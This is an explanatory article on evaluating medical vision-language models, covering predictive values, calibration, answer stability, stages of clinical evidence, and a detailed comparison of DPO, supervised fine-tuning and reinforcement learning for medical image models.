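# What medical AI must show before clinicians rely on it: preference training, benchmark gains and evidence of clinical reliability

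## Clinical decision support, medical vision-language models and the meaning of reliability

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations to use in a decision. The physician remains responsible for that decision. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a reference page from the US government's health-IT office, lists computer alerts, order sets for particular conditions, summaries of patient data and diagnostic support as examples. Such a tool needs more than correct content to be useful. *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) repeats a standard formula for CDS, which is that the right information has to reach the right person, in the right format, through the right channel and at the right time.

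Software that interprets medical images is one branch of clinical decision support (CDS). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that US law exempts some CDS from device regulation, but not software intended to analyse a medical image. Developers now build such software on large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take an image and text and produce text. They increasingly train these models on preferences between pairs of answers and report the resulting gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. How much weight a clinician should give such a gain depends on what the benchmark measured and how closely its cases resemble those in the clinic.

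### From one finding to open questions

Most older imaging programs do one job. For example, a program for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, either flags a CT scan or does not. Because the program has one task and two possible outputs, an evaluator can run it on a few thousand scans, count the correct and incorrect results, and know what those counts measure.

An LVLM has no such boundary. The same model may answer a question about pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), describe a skin lesion and draft a full chest X-ray report. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for a meeting of its advisers, describes the consequences. Users can type anything, so nobody can test every input before the product goes on sale. A slight change in phrasing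 can change the output. The limits of the intended use also become hard to define. For example, a product meant to summarise a consultation might generate a diagnosis that nobody had raised.

A drafted report is also harder to grade than a flag, which is either right or wrong. The report may contain ten statements, one of which puts the finding in the wrong lung, and may omit another that mattered more than the rest.

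### How an LVLM produces an answer

An image encoder, which is a neural network, first turns the pixels into lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture. A small layer called a projector then converts those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted numbers and the user's question and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the image, the question and the text so far. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process and shows that developers can keep a trained encoder while swapping in a new projector and language model.

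MedGemma 1.5 is an open medical model with 4 billion parameters. According to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), its encoder accepts only two-dimensional images of 896 by 896 pixels, so the model receives a CT volume as a stack of at most 85 slices, which take up to 21,760 tokens. Google offers the model as a base for developers and warns against deploying it without further clinical fine-tuning.

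The language model has learned the usual patterns of medical text, so it can produce a fluent, plausible report even when the encoder gives it little useful information about the image. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that the image influenced the output.

Developers then adapt the model with further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply an image, a question and a reference answer, and adjust the model to make the reference answer more probable. In preference training, they supply two answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine forms of DPO in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language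 Models*. In one, the better answer is the reference answer, and the worse one is a version of it with false statements inserted by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In another, the model writes the worse answer itself after receiving the image with noise added.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model examples to imitate, and preference training adds examples to avoid. Both push it towards text that a person or another program has marked as good. The training does not measure whether the model's answers about patients also become correct more often.

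### Sensitivity, specificity and the patients behind an alarm

Four measures describe how accurately a program flags disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

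Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition. A clinician looking at an alarm does not know the true condition and needs the positive predictive value, which also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a hospital runs a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease, the program would flag 45 of the 50 sick patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only about 32% of those 140 alarms would be correct. On a test set in which half the patients are sick, 90% of the same program's alarms would be correct.

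| | 5% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 500 |
| True alarms | 45 | 450 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The program is the same in both columns, and its accuracy is 90% in each. But a clinician who learned from the balanced test set to expect nine in ten alarms to be correct would find that two in three are false on the ward.

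Accuracy can also mislead because, at 5% prevalence, software that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used one block of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, so answering Yes every time would score 100%. One of the medical models tested, LLaVA-Med-7B, did answer Yes to everything. Researchers guard against this with balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, on which any constant answer scores 50%. But balanced accuracy leaves out prevalence by design, so it is 90% in both columns of the table, and knowing it would not correct the clinician's expectation about alarms.

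When a condition is rare, most of a real product's alerts can be false, as the arithmetic predicts. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of a cleared program for detecting incidental pulmonary embolism, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alerts are false. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a cancer centre that ran such software on the routine scans of more than 3,000 patients. Sensitivity and specificity were both above 97%, but 68 of the 104 alerts were wrong.

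That trade-off may still be worthwhile. If a radiologist checks each alert, finding 36 clots takes 68 extra looks. If an alert alone led to blood-thinning drugs, the consequences of false alerts would be much more serious. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* similarly concludes that software that detects bleeding in the skull is acceptable for deciding which scan a radiologist opens first but not for deciding treatment, because only about 50% to 61% of its alerts are right among unselected emergency patients.

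Negative predictive value misleads in the opposite direction, because it looks excellent when a disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a value of 99.7% for pneumothorax in an emergency department. Only 4 of the 346 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the software found 3 of them. Software that flagged nobody would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8%.

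### Calibration

Many models also attach a confidence to each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy in eight open general-purpose models answering questions about medical images. It estimated confidence by drawing 20 answers to each question. All eight models were overconfident. The most accurate, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 65% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%. Larger models were generally no better calibrated than smaller ones, and changing the prompt did not reliably help.

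Byun and colleagues got much better results with a simple correction, a curve fitted on held-out cases that maps the model's confidence to its observed accuracy. For mid-sized models that state their confidence in words, this cut the expected calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. But the correction rescales the confidence scores without changing their order, so a wrong answer given with high confidence still ranks above a right answer given with less. A model that was right 65% of the time and attached 65% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the errors. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, addressed both problems in training. They report that calibration error fell by 60% or more and that the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least 26% better.

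### Four things that people call reliability

Papers and product pages use "reliable" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Benchmarks report average accuracy, which counts every question equally. The benchmarks that Byun and colleagues used include questions about which plane a scan shows as well as about abnormalities, so a gain may come from answers that don't affect treatment. Average accuracy also does not distinguish severe errors, which could change a diagnosis or treatment, from trivial ones.

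Reliability also includes stability, meaning that equivalent questions get the same answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) put about 27,000 chest X-ray questions to nine models, wording each question in several ways with the same meaning, and found that the rate of changed answers ranged from 3% to 37% depending on the model. Swapping a term for its synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the fewest answers, while rephrasing "Is there X?" as "Can X be identified?" changed far more. Accuracy can miss these changes. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed between 8% and 23% of the answers of four pathology systems with no detectable change in accuracy. This can happen because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same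 even though twenty patients get a different answer.

It is easy to make a model's answers stable without making them reliable. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model for consistency alone taught it to give the same answer to every question.

The third property is visual grounding, the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows. It can conflict with stability. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the larger of two MedGemma models changed its answers less often than the smaller one when questions were reworded (9.4% against 18.2%), but 85% of its answers also stayed the same when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, against 66% for the smaller model. Some of its stability probably came from ignoring the image, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove this, since the default answer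 may happen to be correct. Lotfinia and colleagues used a stricter test, replacing the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite finding, so that a correct answer should change. Even the systems that did use the image left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged after the swap.

The last property is safety in use, which depends on both the model and the people working with it. A clinician may ignore a correct alert, or may show automation bias by accepting a wrong one despite other evidence. Good scores on the first three properties make safe use more likely, but they don't measure how clinicians act on the output in practice, such as when they are tired at the end of a shift.

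### The stages of evidence

Different kinds of study provide evidence on these properties, and developers usually carry them out in roughly the order below. Products already on the market have reached very different stages. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for eye images, reports published evidence that includes a randomized trial for LumineticsCore but nothing beyond retrospective tests for MONA DR.

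| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How models compare on the same fixed questions | Performance on a hospital's own patients |
| Retrospective test on real patients | Accuracy on past cases from a named place | Whether the software copes with live data, or changes care |
| Shadow deployment | Accuracy on live cases, with the output hidden from those giving care | How clinicians respond to the output |
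| Reader study | Whether clinicians read the same cases better with the software than without | Behaviour under real workload, with real consequences |
| Prospective study | Performance in routine work, on cases collected as they arrive | Whether the software caused a change in outcomes, if there is no fair comparison group |
| Randomized trial | Whether using the software changes the outcomes that the trial measures | Rare harms, or effects in very different settings |
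| Postmarket monitoring | Faults and declines in performance after sale | Cause and effect, in most cases |

A benchmark's size does not make it evidence of clinical reliability. For *MedBench v4*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 700,000 tasks with clinicians from over 500 institutions. The highest-scoring system got 88.9 out of 100 on safety tasks, but they write that reducing real-world risk will require prospective validation.

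Retrospective results vary from place to place. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* compares tests of one program for detecting embolisms. Its sensitivity was 82.5% on one set of about 3,000 chest scans and 95.5% on another of similar size. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because only 1.3% of the first set, or roughly 40 patients, had a clot, so each missed case lowers sensitivity by about 2.5 points.

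Shadow deployment tests software on the current case mix and image quality. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that older data may not capture these. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team ran chest X-ray software this way and reviewed its output afterwards. Nobody treating patients saw the results, so they could not cause automation bias or benefit patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) finds that methods for such silent trials are not yet standardised.

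Lotfinia and colleagues use the term "reader study" for a comparison of radiologists with models, which does not show how a radiologist performs with a model's help. Prospective studies can expose trade-offs in daily work. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that when three programs for detecting bleeding in the skull ran in routine emergency care, the one with the highest sensitivity also had significantly lower specificity than the other two.

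Randomized trials measure most directly whether patients benefit, but they are expensive. *AI as an intervention* therefore argues for using silent trials and existing data to choose the best candidate first, and for designing the trial itself around patient outcomes and safety. Even a good trial result can go out of date as patients, scanners and medical practice change. The FDA adds a difficulty specific to generative products, which is that the manufacturer may have built on another company's model, with little information about that model's data and little control over when it changes.

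## Nine preference-training methods tested on two medical models

A benchmark gain after preference training may come from the extra training on medical questions rather than from the preference method. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained two medical models with nine versions of DPO and, for comparison, with plain SFT on the same source examples. A physician and a medical student then reviewed a sample of the outputs for errors.

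### The DPO loss

In the older approach to preference training, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without the reward model.

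Their derivation assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It also uses a known result that, for the best possible model under the drift penalty, an answer's reward equals β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Subtracting one reward from the other removes the shared term and leaves only the language model's probabilities, so developers can train directly on the pairs of answers.

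For an image m, a question q, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training tries to reduce this number, the loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | m, q)] − β log [π(y⁻ | m, q) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | m, q)] )

- π(y⁺ | m, q) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of the better answer, after receiving the image and the question.
- π₀ is the same probability from the frozen copy of the starting model.
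- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so σ(0) is 0.5.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia in the left lung. The better answer is "There is consolidation in the left lung" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air). The worse answer is identical except that it says "right" instead of "left". The table uses invented probabilities and sets β at 0.1, the value used in the *mDPO* experiments (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

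| | Probability of "left" answer | Probability of "right" answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.640 |
| After training, outcome B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.640 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In outcome A, the correct answer has become 1.5 times as probable and the wrong answer half as probable, so the first ratio is three times the second. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and multiplying it by β gives 0.11. σ(0.11) is about 0.527, so the loss is 0.640.

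Outcome B has the same loss, although the correct answer has fallen to half its starting probability. The wrong answer has fallen to a sixth of its starting probability, so the first ratio is again three times the second. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, such as "The lungs are clear", which do not enter into the loss.

Wang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answer often did fall during DPO on models that take images. One remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss, called negative log-likelihood (NLL), on the preferred answer. Another is to add an anchor, a penalty that grows as the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was in the frozen copy.

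The left-right pair is also unusually well controlled, because its two answers differ by only one word. When the answers also differ in phrasing, the model can lower the loss by learning the phrasing. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) identifies this problem in medical reports.

### Altering the text, the image or both

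In the original DPO work, people judged which answer was better. Most of the nine methods instead paired the reference answer with an artificially created alternative, so no clinician ranked those pairs.

Five of the methods alter only the text, as in the left-right example. *MedAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model's probabilities do not depend on the image, the loss is the same whichever X-ray accompanies the question, so training does nothing to make the model use the image. Wang and colleagues had already shown the problem with non-medical pictures. They trained a small model on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images did as well or slightly better on a test of invented content.

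Two methods therefore alter only the image, pairing the original X-ray with a damaged copy and keeping the same answer ("consolidation in the left lung"). The loss has the same form as before, but its second ratio uses the correct answer's probability given the damaged image. A model that ignored the image would have two equal ratios and could not get the loss below 0.693. To lower it, the model has to make the correct answer's ratio higher with the intact X-ray than with the damaged one.

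The last two methods combine both kinds of pair. Wang and colleagues' mDPO randomly crops the image to make the worse version and adds the anchor described above. With their 3-billion-parameter model, 42% of responses contained invented content under mDPO, compared with 56% under plain DPO.

Randomly cropping an X-ray may not remove the diseased area. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead used a detection program to find the region most likely to show disease, and added noise there. It also gave some pairs more weight than others, because an absurd error, such as a gallstone in the lung, is easy to reject and so teaches the model little. It weighted each false answer by its clinical relevance, as rated by several medical language models, and each altered image by the detection program's confidence.

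### The two models and the tests

Kim and colleagues used LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two open medical models with 7 billion parameters each. They drew 10,000 examples from each model's training data and built both the SFT set and the preference pairs from them. In most methods, DPO therefore used the same correct answers as SFT, plus worse answers or damaged images. If DPO did no better than SFT, those additions had no measurable benefit. The team also tuned the training settings separately for SFT and DPO.

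The team tested the models on three tasks. The first was answering questions, scored by average accuracy across two radiology datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and one pathology dataset, PathVQA. The second was captioning 164 images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical exams. The third was writing findings for 1,031 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection.

Captions and reports have no single correct wording, so GPT-4o split each reference text into separate statements and checked the model's output against them. Completeness is the share of reference statements that the output conveys, with half credit for a partial match. Contradiction is the share that the output contradicts.

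### Most of the gain came from extra training

All nine DPO methods raised question-answering accuracy on both models, from a starting point of 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and 49.1% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Method | What the worse half of the pair is | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Hallu | Reference answer with false statements inserted by GPT-4o | +2.6 | +4.1 |
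| Text-Hallu + NLL | The same, with the SFT loss added | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| Text-Noise | The model's own answer to a noisy image | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | The same, with the SFT loss added | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| IRPO | Of 20 answers from the model, the one least like the reference in wording | +0.3 | +3.6 |
| Image-Noise | The image with noise added | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Image-ROI | The image with noise over the likely diseased region | +2.3 | +3.3 |
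| mDPO | A cropped image, and the model's answer to it | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| MMedPO | A false answer from GPT-4o, and noise over the likely diseased region | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| SFT, for comparison | None | +2.3 | +2.8 |

SFT alone gained 2.3 points on LLaVA-Med and 2.8 on HuatuoGPT-Vision. The nine DPO methods gained between 0.3 and 4.1 points, with averages of about 1.8 on LLaVA-Med and 2.7 on HuatuoGPT-Vision, slightly less than SFT on both models. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. A developer who compared a DPO model only with its starting point could truthfully report an improvement of four points, but SFT would also have produced most of it.

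The ranking of methods also differed between the two models. mDPO was second best on LLaVA-Med but second worst on HuatuoGPT-Vision. IRPO tied for last on LLaVA-Med but came second on HuatuoGPT-Vision.

On LLaVA-Med, the gains also depended on when training stopped. After three passes through the data, every DPO method matched or beat the starting model. After four passes, all nine scored below it, and MMedPO had dropped to 32%. SFT stayed at 41% to 42%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision had no comparable drop.

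These results conflict with the earlier ones for MMedPO. Zhu and colleagues reported that MMedPO raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on SLAKE's closed-ended questions from 61.3% to 73.1%, compared with 65.6% for SFT. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MMedPO gained less than SFT on both models. Zhu and colleagues trained their SFT models on data from the same collections that supplied the test questions, whereas Kim and colleagues used each model's general medical training data. A method might help a model specialise in one dataset but add little to broader training.

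The MMedPO team's large gains on reports are easier to explain, because SFT accounts for most of them. The team scored reports by how much their wording overlapped with the reference. On one chest X-ray collection, MMedPO raised the average overlap score from 14.6 to 23.5, but SFT alone raised it to 22.8.

### Better captions, worse reports

On LLaVA-Med, three methods (Text-Hallu, Image-ROI and MMedPO) improved completeness and contradiction rates for captions but worsened both for chest X-ray reports. With Text-Hallu, caption completeness rose from 9.1% to 12.2% and contradiction fell from 19.6% to 13.9%. In reports, completeness fell from 15.8% to 11.0% and contradiction rose slightly, from 11.9% to 12.4%.

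The worse answers in the preference pairs cannot fully explain the drop in report completeness, because SFT, which does not train on them, lowered it just as much, to 11.0%. Only IRPO and Text-Noise raised report completeness, to 18.3% and 17.7%, and neither improved caption completeness much.

The contradiction score is hard to interpret alone, because a model can avoid conflicting with the reference by stating less. Image-Noise had the lowest score for LLaVA-Med's captions, 9.4%, but its completeness also fell, to 8.2%.

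HuatuoGPT-Vision did not show this pattern. SFT and every DPO method reduced contradictions in its captions, and report completeness changed by at most one point. Kim and colleagues caution that many of the differences on captions and reports are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Scores were also low throughout. Even LLaVA-Med's best captions conveyed only about an eighth of what the reference captions contained.

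### Fewer severe errors and more minor ones

Kim and colleagues added a review of 80 cases (40 captions and 40 reports) to grade the severity of errors made by four versions of LLaVA-Med. A rehabilitation physician and a medical student compared each output with the reference text and judged how badly the model had misread the image. They classed an error as severe if the model misread something essential to interpreting the case, and as minor if the error would not substantially affect the diagnosis.

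| | No error | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: starting model | 10% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Captions: SFT | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Captions: Text-Hallu | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Captions: MMedPO | 15% | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| Reports: starting model | 2.5% | 15% | 82.5% |
| Reports: SFT | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Reports: Text-Hallu | 5% | 35% | 57.5% |
| Reports: MMedPO | 2.5% | 35% | 60% |

(The published figures for the last two rows add up to 97.5%, which leaves one case in each unaccounted for. The paper's introduction also gives the starting rate of severe caption errors as 90%, which is the severe and minor errors added together.)

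With Text-Hallu, the number of captions with severe errors fell from 33 of 40 to 20, which is still half. Captions with minor errors rose from 3 to 12, and error-free captions from 4 to 8. Most of the improvement was therefore a shift from severe errors to minor ones, which is still useful because a minor error is by definition unlikely to change the diagnosis.

Text-Hallu and SFT were only 0.3 points apart on question answering, but 50% of Text-Hallu's captions had severe errors, compared with 85% of SFT's. This difference is the study's best evidence for preference training. The conclusion that SFT does as well as DPO holds for accuracy on benchmark questions but may not hold for the errors that matter most.

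With only 40 cases, a count of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%, and a count of 33 with a rate of about 68% to 91%. The fall in severe caption errors is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. There are also too few cases to establish that Text-Hallu is better than MMedPO.

For reports, the reviewers found fewer severe errors in Text-Hallu's output than in the starting model's, but by the automatic scores Text-Hallu's reports conveyed less of the reference text. Vagueness may explain part of this difference. The reviewers found 22 locations in Text-Hallu's reports that were too broad, such as "right lung" where the reference had "right lower lobe", compared with 9 in the starting model's. A vague location is less dangerous than a wrong one, but a radiologist would have to go back to the image to find the abnormality.

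The two reviewers agreed closely in a check on 30 outputs, scoring about 0.9 for agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues argue that the task did not need a radiologist because the reviewers had a reference text for every case. This is reasonable for spotting that an output names the wrong lung, but less convincing for deciding which errors would mislead a radiologist. A reference report can also omit a finding.

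### Pairs aimed at four visual errors

Many of the mistakes in the reviewers' notes fell into four types: the model mistook one kind of image for another, confused left with right or upper with lower, named the wrong body part, or gave too vague a location. To address these more directly, Kim and colleagues built new pairs in which the better and worse versions differed in only one of these respects.

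The researchers first searched the training examples for keywords such as "CT", "lung" or "right". GPT-4o then replaced the keyword with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the answer unchanged. To make image pairs, they looked for a real image that differed in the same respect, such as one with the disease on the other side. A model has to identify the side to choose between these two images, whereas it can often tell that an image is noisy without knowing any medicine.

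After training on 10,000 such examples, LLaVA-Med answered 45.6% of the benchmark questions correctly. The best of the nine earlier methods had reached 42.0%, and SFT 41.0%. Scores ranged only from 45.4% to 45.6% whether the pairs altered the text, the image or both. Accuracy also rose on the questions related to each type of error. However, the model still answered only 36.0% of questions about side or position correctly, up from 26.6% before any training and 32.9% with the best earlier method.

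Some of this gain may come from choosing training examples that resemble the test questions, because the SFT model in the comparison had trained on the original 10,000 examples and not on the targeted ones. This is more likely because the team used the same keywords to select training examples and to sort the test questions. Kim and colleagues also measured the gain only on question answering and did not repeat the expert review, so nobody knows whether the targeted model makes fewer severe errors when it writes a caption or report.

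### Newer models and checkable answers

Both models in the study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that MedGemma and other newer models might respond differently. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 58.1% on the same questions, well above every trained version of either medical model. But a higher starting score does not show whether preference training adds anything that SFT would not.

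Some newer work keeps preference pairs but changes how training uses them. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) tests one such method on HuatuoGPT-Vision and on Qwen3-VL-4B, a more recent general-purpose model. The method updates only the language model and leaves the image encoder frozen, so it can change how the model uses the encoder's output but cannot recover details the encoder failed to capture.

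Other developers have replaced preference pairs with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that this method needs no human annotation during training. The model answers a multiple-choice question several times, a program compares each chosen letter with the answer key, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Developers don't need to create false answers or damaged images as substitutes for what a clinician would reject.

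*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) studied what such training changes by measuring how often a model's default answer was right and how often at least one of up to 16 sampled answers was right. The second figure indicates whether the model can produce the correct answer at all, although on a two-option question 16 random guesses would nearly always include it. In these comparisons, medical SFT raised both figures. Reinforcement learning mainly raised the first, by making the model default to correct answers it could already produce some of the time. Training on one kind of image barely changed accuracy on a very different kind.

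The same study tested the image encoders separately and found that medical SFT made them better at distinguishing diseases and tissues, while reinforcement learning did not do so consistently. That fits the visual errors Kim and colleagues found, since a model that cannot extract a finding from the image has no correct answer for training to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning still produced gains after SFT. Jeddi and colleagues used 8,000 questions to apply it to a medical model that had already had extensive SFT, and the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. Accuracy on VQA-RAD, which Kim and colleagues also used, stayed at 79%.

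Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a gain of similar size in *InfiMed2*. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks, and its overall score rose from 64.8% to 66.7%. Their 27-billion-parameter model reached 73.7% with SFT and no reinforcement learning, close to the 73.9% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. They add that accuracy doesn't establish the quality of a model's explanations, because a model can choose the right option for the wrong medical reason. Neither study compared reinforcement learning with an equal amount of further SFT, so the question Kim and colleagues asked about DPO also remains open for reinforcement learning.

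A chest X-ray report has no answer letter to check, so in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded their model, UniRG-CXR, for agreeing with the reference report on several automatic measures. For one of these measures, another language model counted clinical errors. In a separate experiment on one dataset, they compared the stages of training using a combined quality score (higher is better). SFT alone scored 0.96 and reinforcement learning alone 0.95. The two in sequence scored 1.11, but that version also had two more passes through the data.

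Unlike the question-answering studies, this one had four radiologists review the model's output. They found an average of 0.29 clinically significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions per UniRG-CXR report, compared with 0.43 and 1.18 for MedVersa, an earlier medical model. The radiologists compared UniRG-CXR with other developers' models and not with its own SFT version, so their review does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

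## Why preference accuracy can rise while medical accuracy does not

Developers can track preference training by its preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the trained model scores the preferred answer higher. This measures how well the model separates two answers it is given, not whether the answers it writes itself are correct. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues studied how preference accuracy can rise while medical accuracy does not, and proposed a training method called FIRE-MPO to make the two improve together.

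### One score for a whole answer

A radiologist comparing two X-ray reports that differ only in "left" and "right" would point to the word that differs. DPO's training data records only which report is better. DPO scores each report by summing over all its words, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two totals.

If the reports are identical apart from that word, this does little harm, because the words before "left" or "right" have the same probability in both reports and cancel out. But most pairs also differ in phrasing, so very different changes to the model can produce the same loss. Suppose the preferred answer is "Opacity in the left lower lobe" (an opacity is a pale patch on the X-ray) and the rejected answer is "The image shows an opacity in the right lower lobe". The table gives invented figures for how much training changes the log-probability of each part.

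| Part of the pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "left" in the preferred answer | +1 | 0 |
| "right" in the rejected answer | −1 | 0 |
| Short opening of the preferred answer | 0 | +1 |
| "The image shows" in the rejected answer | 0 | −1 |
| Difference between the two totals | 2 | 2 |
| Loss, with β at 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Model A has become better at naming the side, while model B has only become less likely to write "The image shows". Both now score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one, so this pair raises the preference accuracy of both, but model B is no more likely than before to put the opacity in the correct lung.

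### Which words receive the reward

Each word's contribution to DPO's score acts as a reward for that word. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues examined whether medical words receive much of this reward. Because a word's reward also depends on its position in the text, they compared different models on the same word in the same context rather than comparing words within a report.

The researchers compared three models trained from the same frozen copy, one each with DPO, MMedPO and FIRE-MPO. Each model scored the same chest X-ray reports from IU-Xray, a public collection, and a medically incorrect version of each report. A separate program tagged the clinical terms, such as findings, body parts and measurements. The researchers recorded which model gave the tagged words the highest reward in each correct report and which gave them the lowest in each incorrect one. As a check, they repeated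 the comparison on the remaining words.

| Share of reports on which each model came first | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports, highest reward on medical words | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct reports, highest reward on other words | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Incorrect reports, lowest reward on medical words | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Incorrect reports, lowest reward on other words | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

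These figures come from ranking three models against each other, so chance is 33.3%. DPO came first on 14% of the correct reports, which does not tell us what share of its reward went to medical words. The table would look the same if DPO had been a close second on all the other correct reports.

The rows for other words show that FIRE-MPO did not just move further from the frozen copy on every word, since it would then have come first on both kinds. But FIRE-MPO applies its reward only to words that carry a clinical difference, so its lead on medical words mostly confirms that the training worked as designed. That lead does not show whether the model reads X-rays better.

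### The style shortcut

Paying clinicians to rank answers is expensive, so developers often treat a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers in question-answering datasets are often only a word or two, such as "No" or "left lung", while models tend to write a paragraph. The preferred answer is therefore usually shorter.

Making short answers more probable lowers the loss on nearly all of these pairs, while learning to recognise consolidation lowers it only on the pairs about consolidation. The model therefore learns to favour short answers first. New pairs built the same way have the same difference in length, so it scores the preferred answer higher in those too. Preference accuracy rises even if the model has learned nothing about the images.

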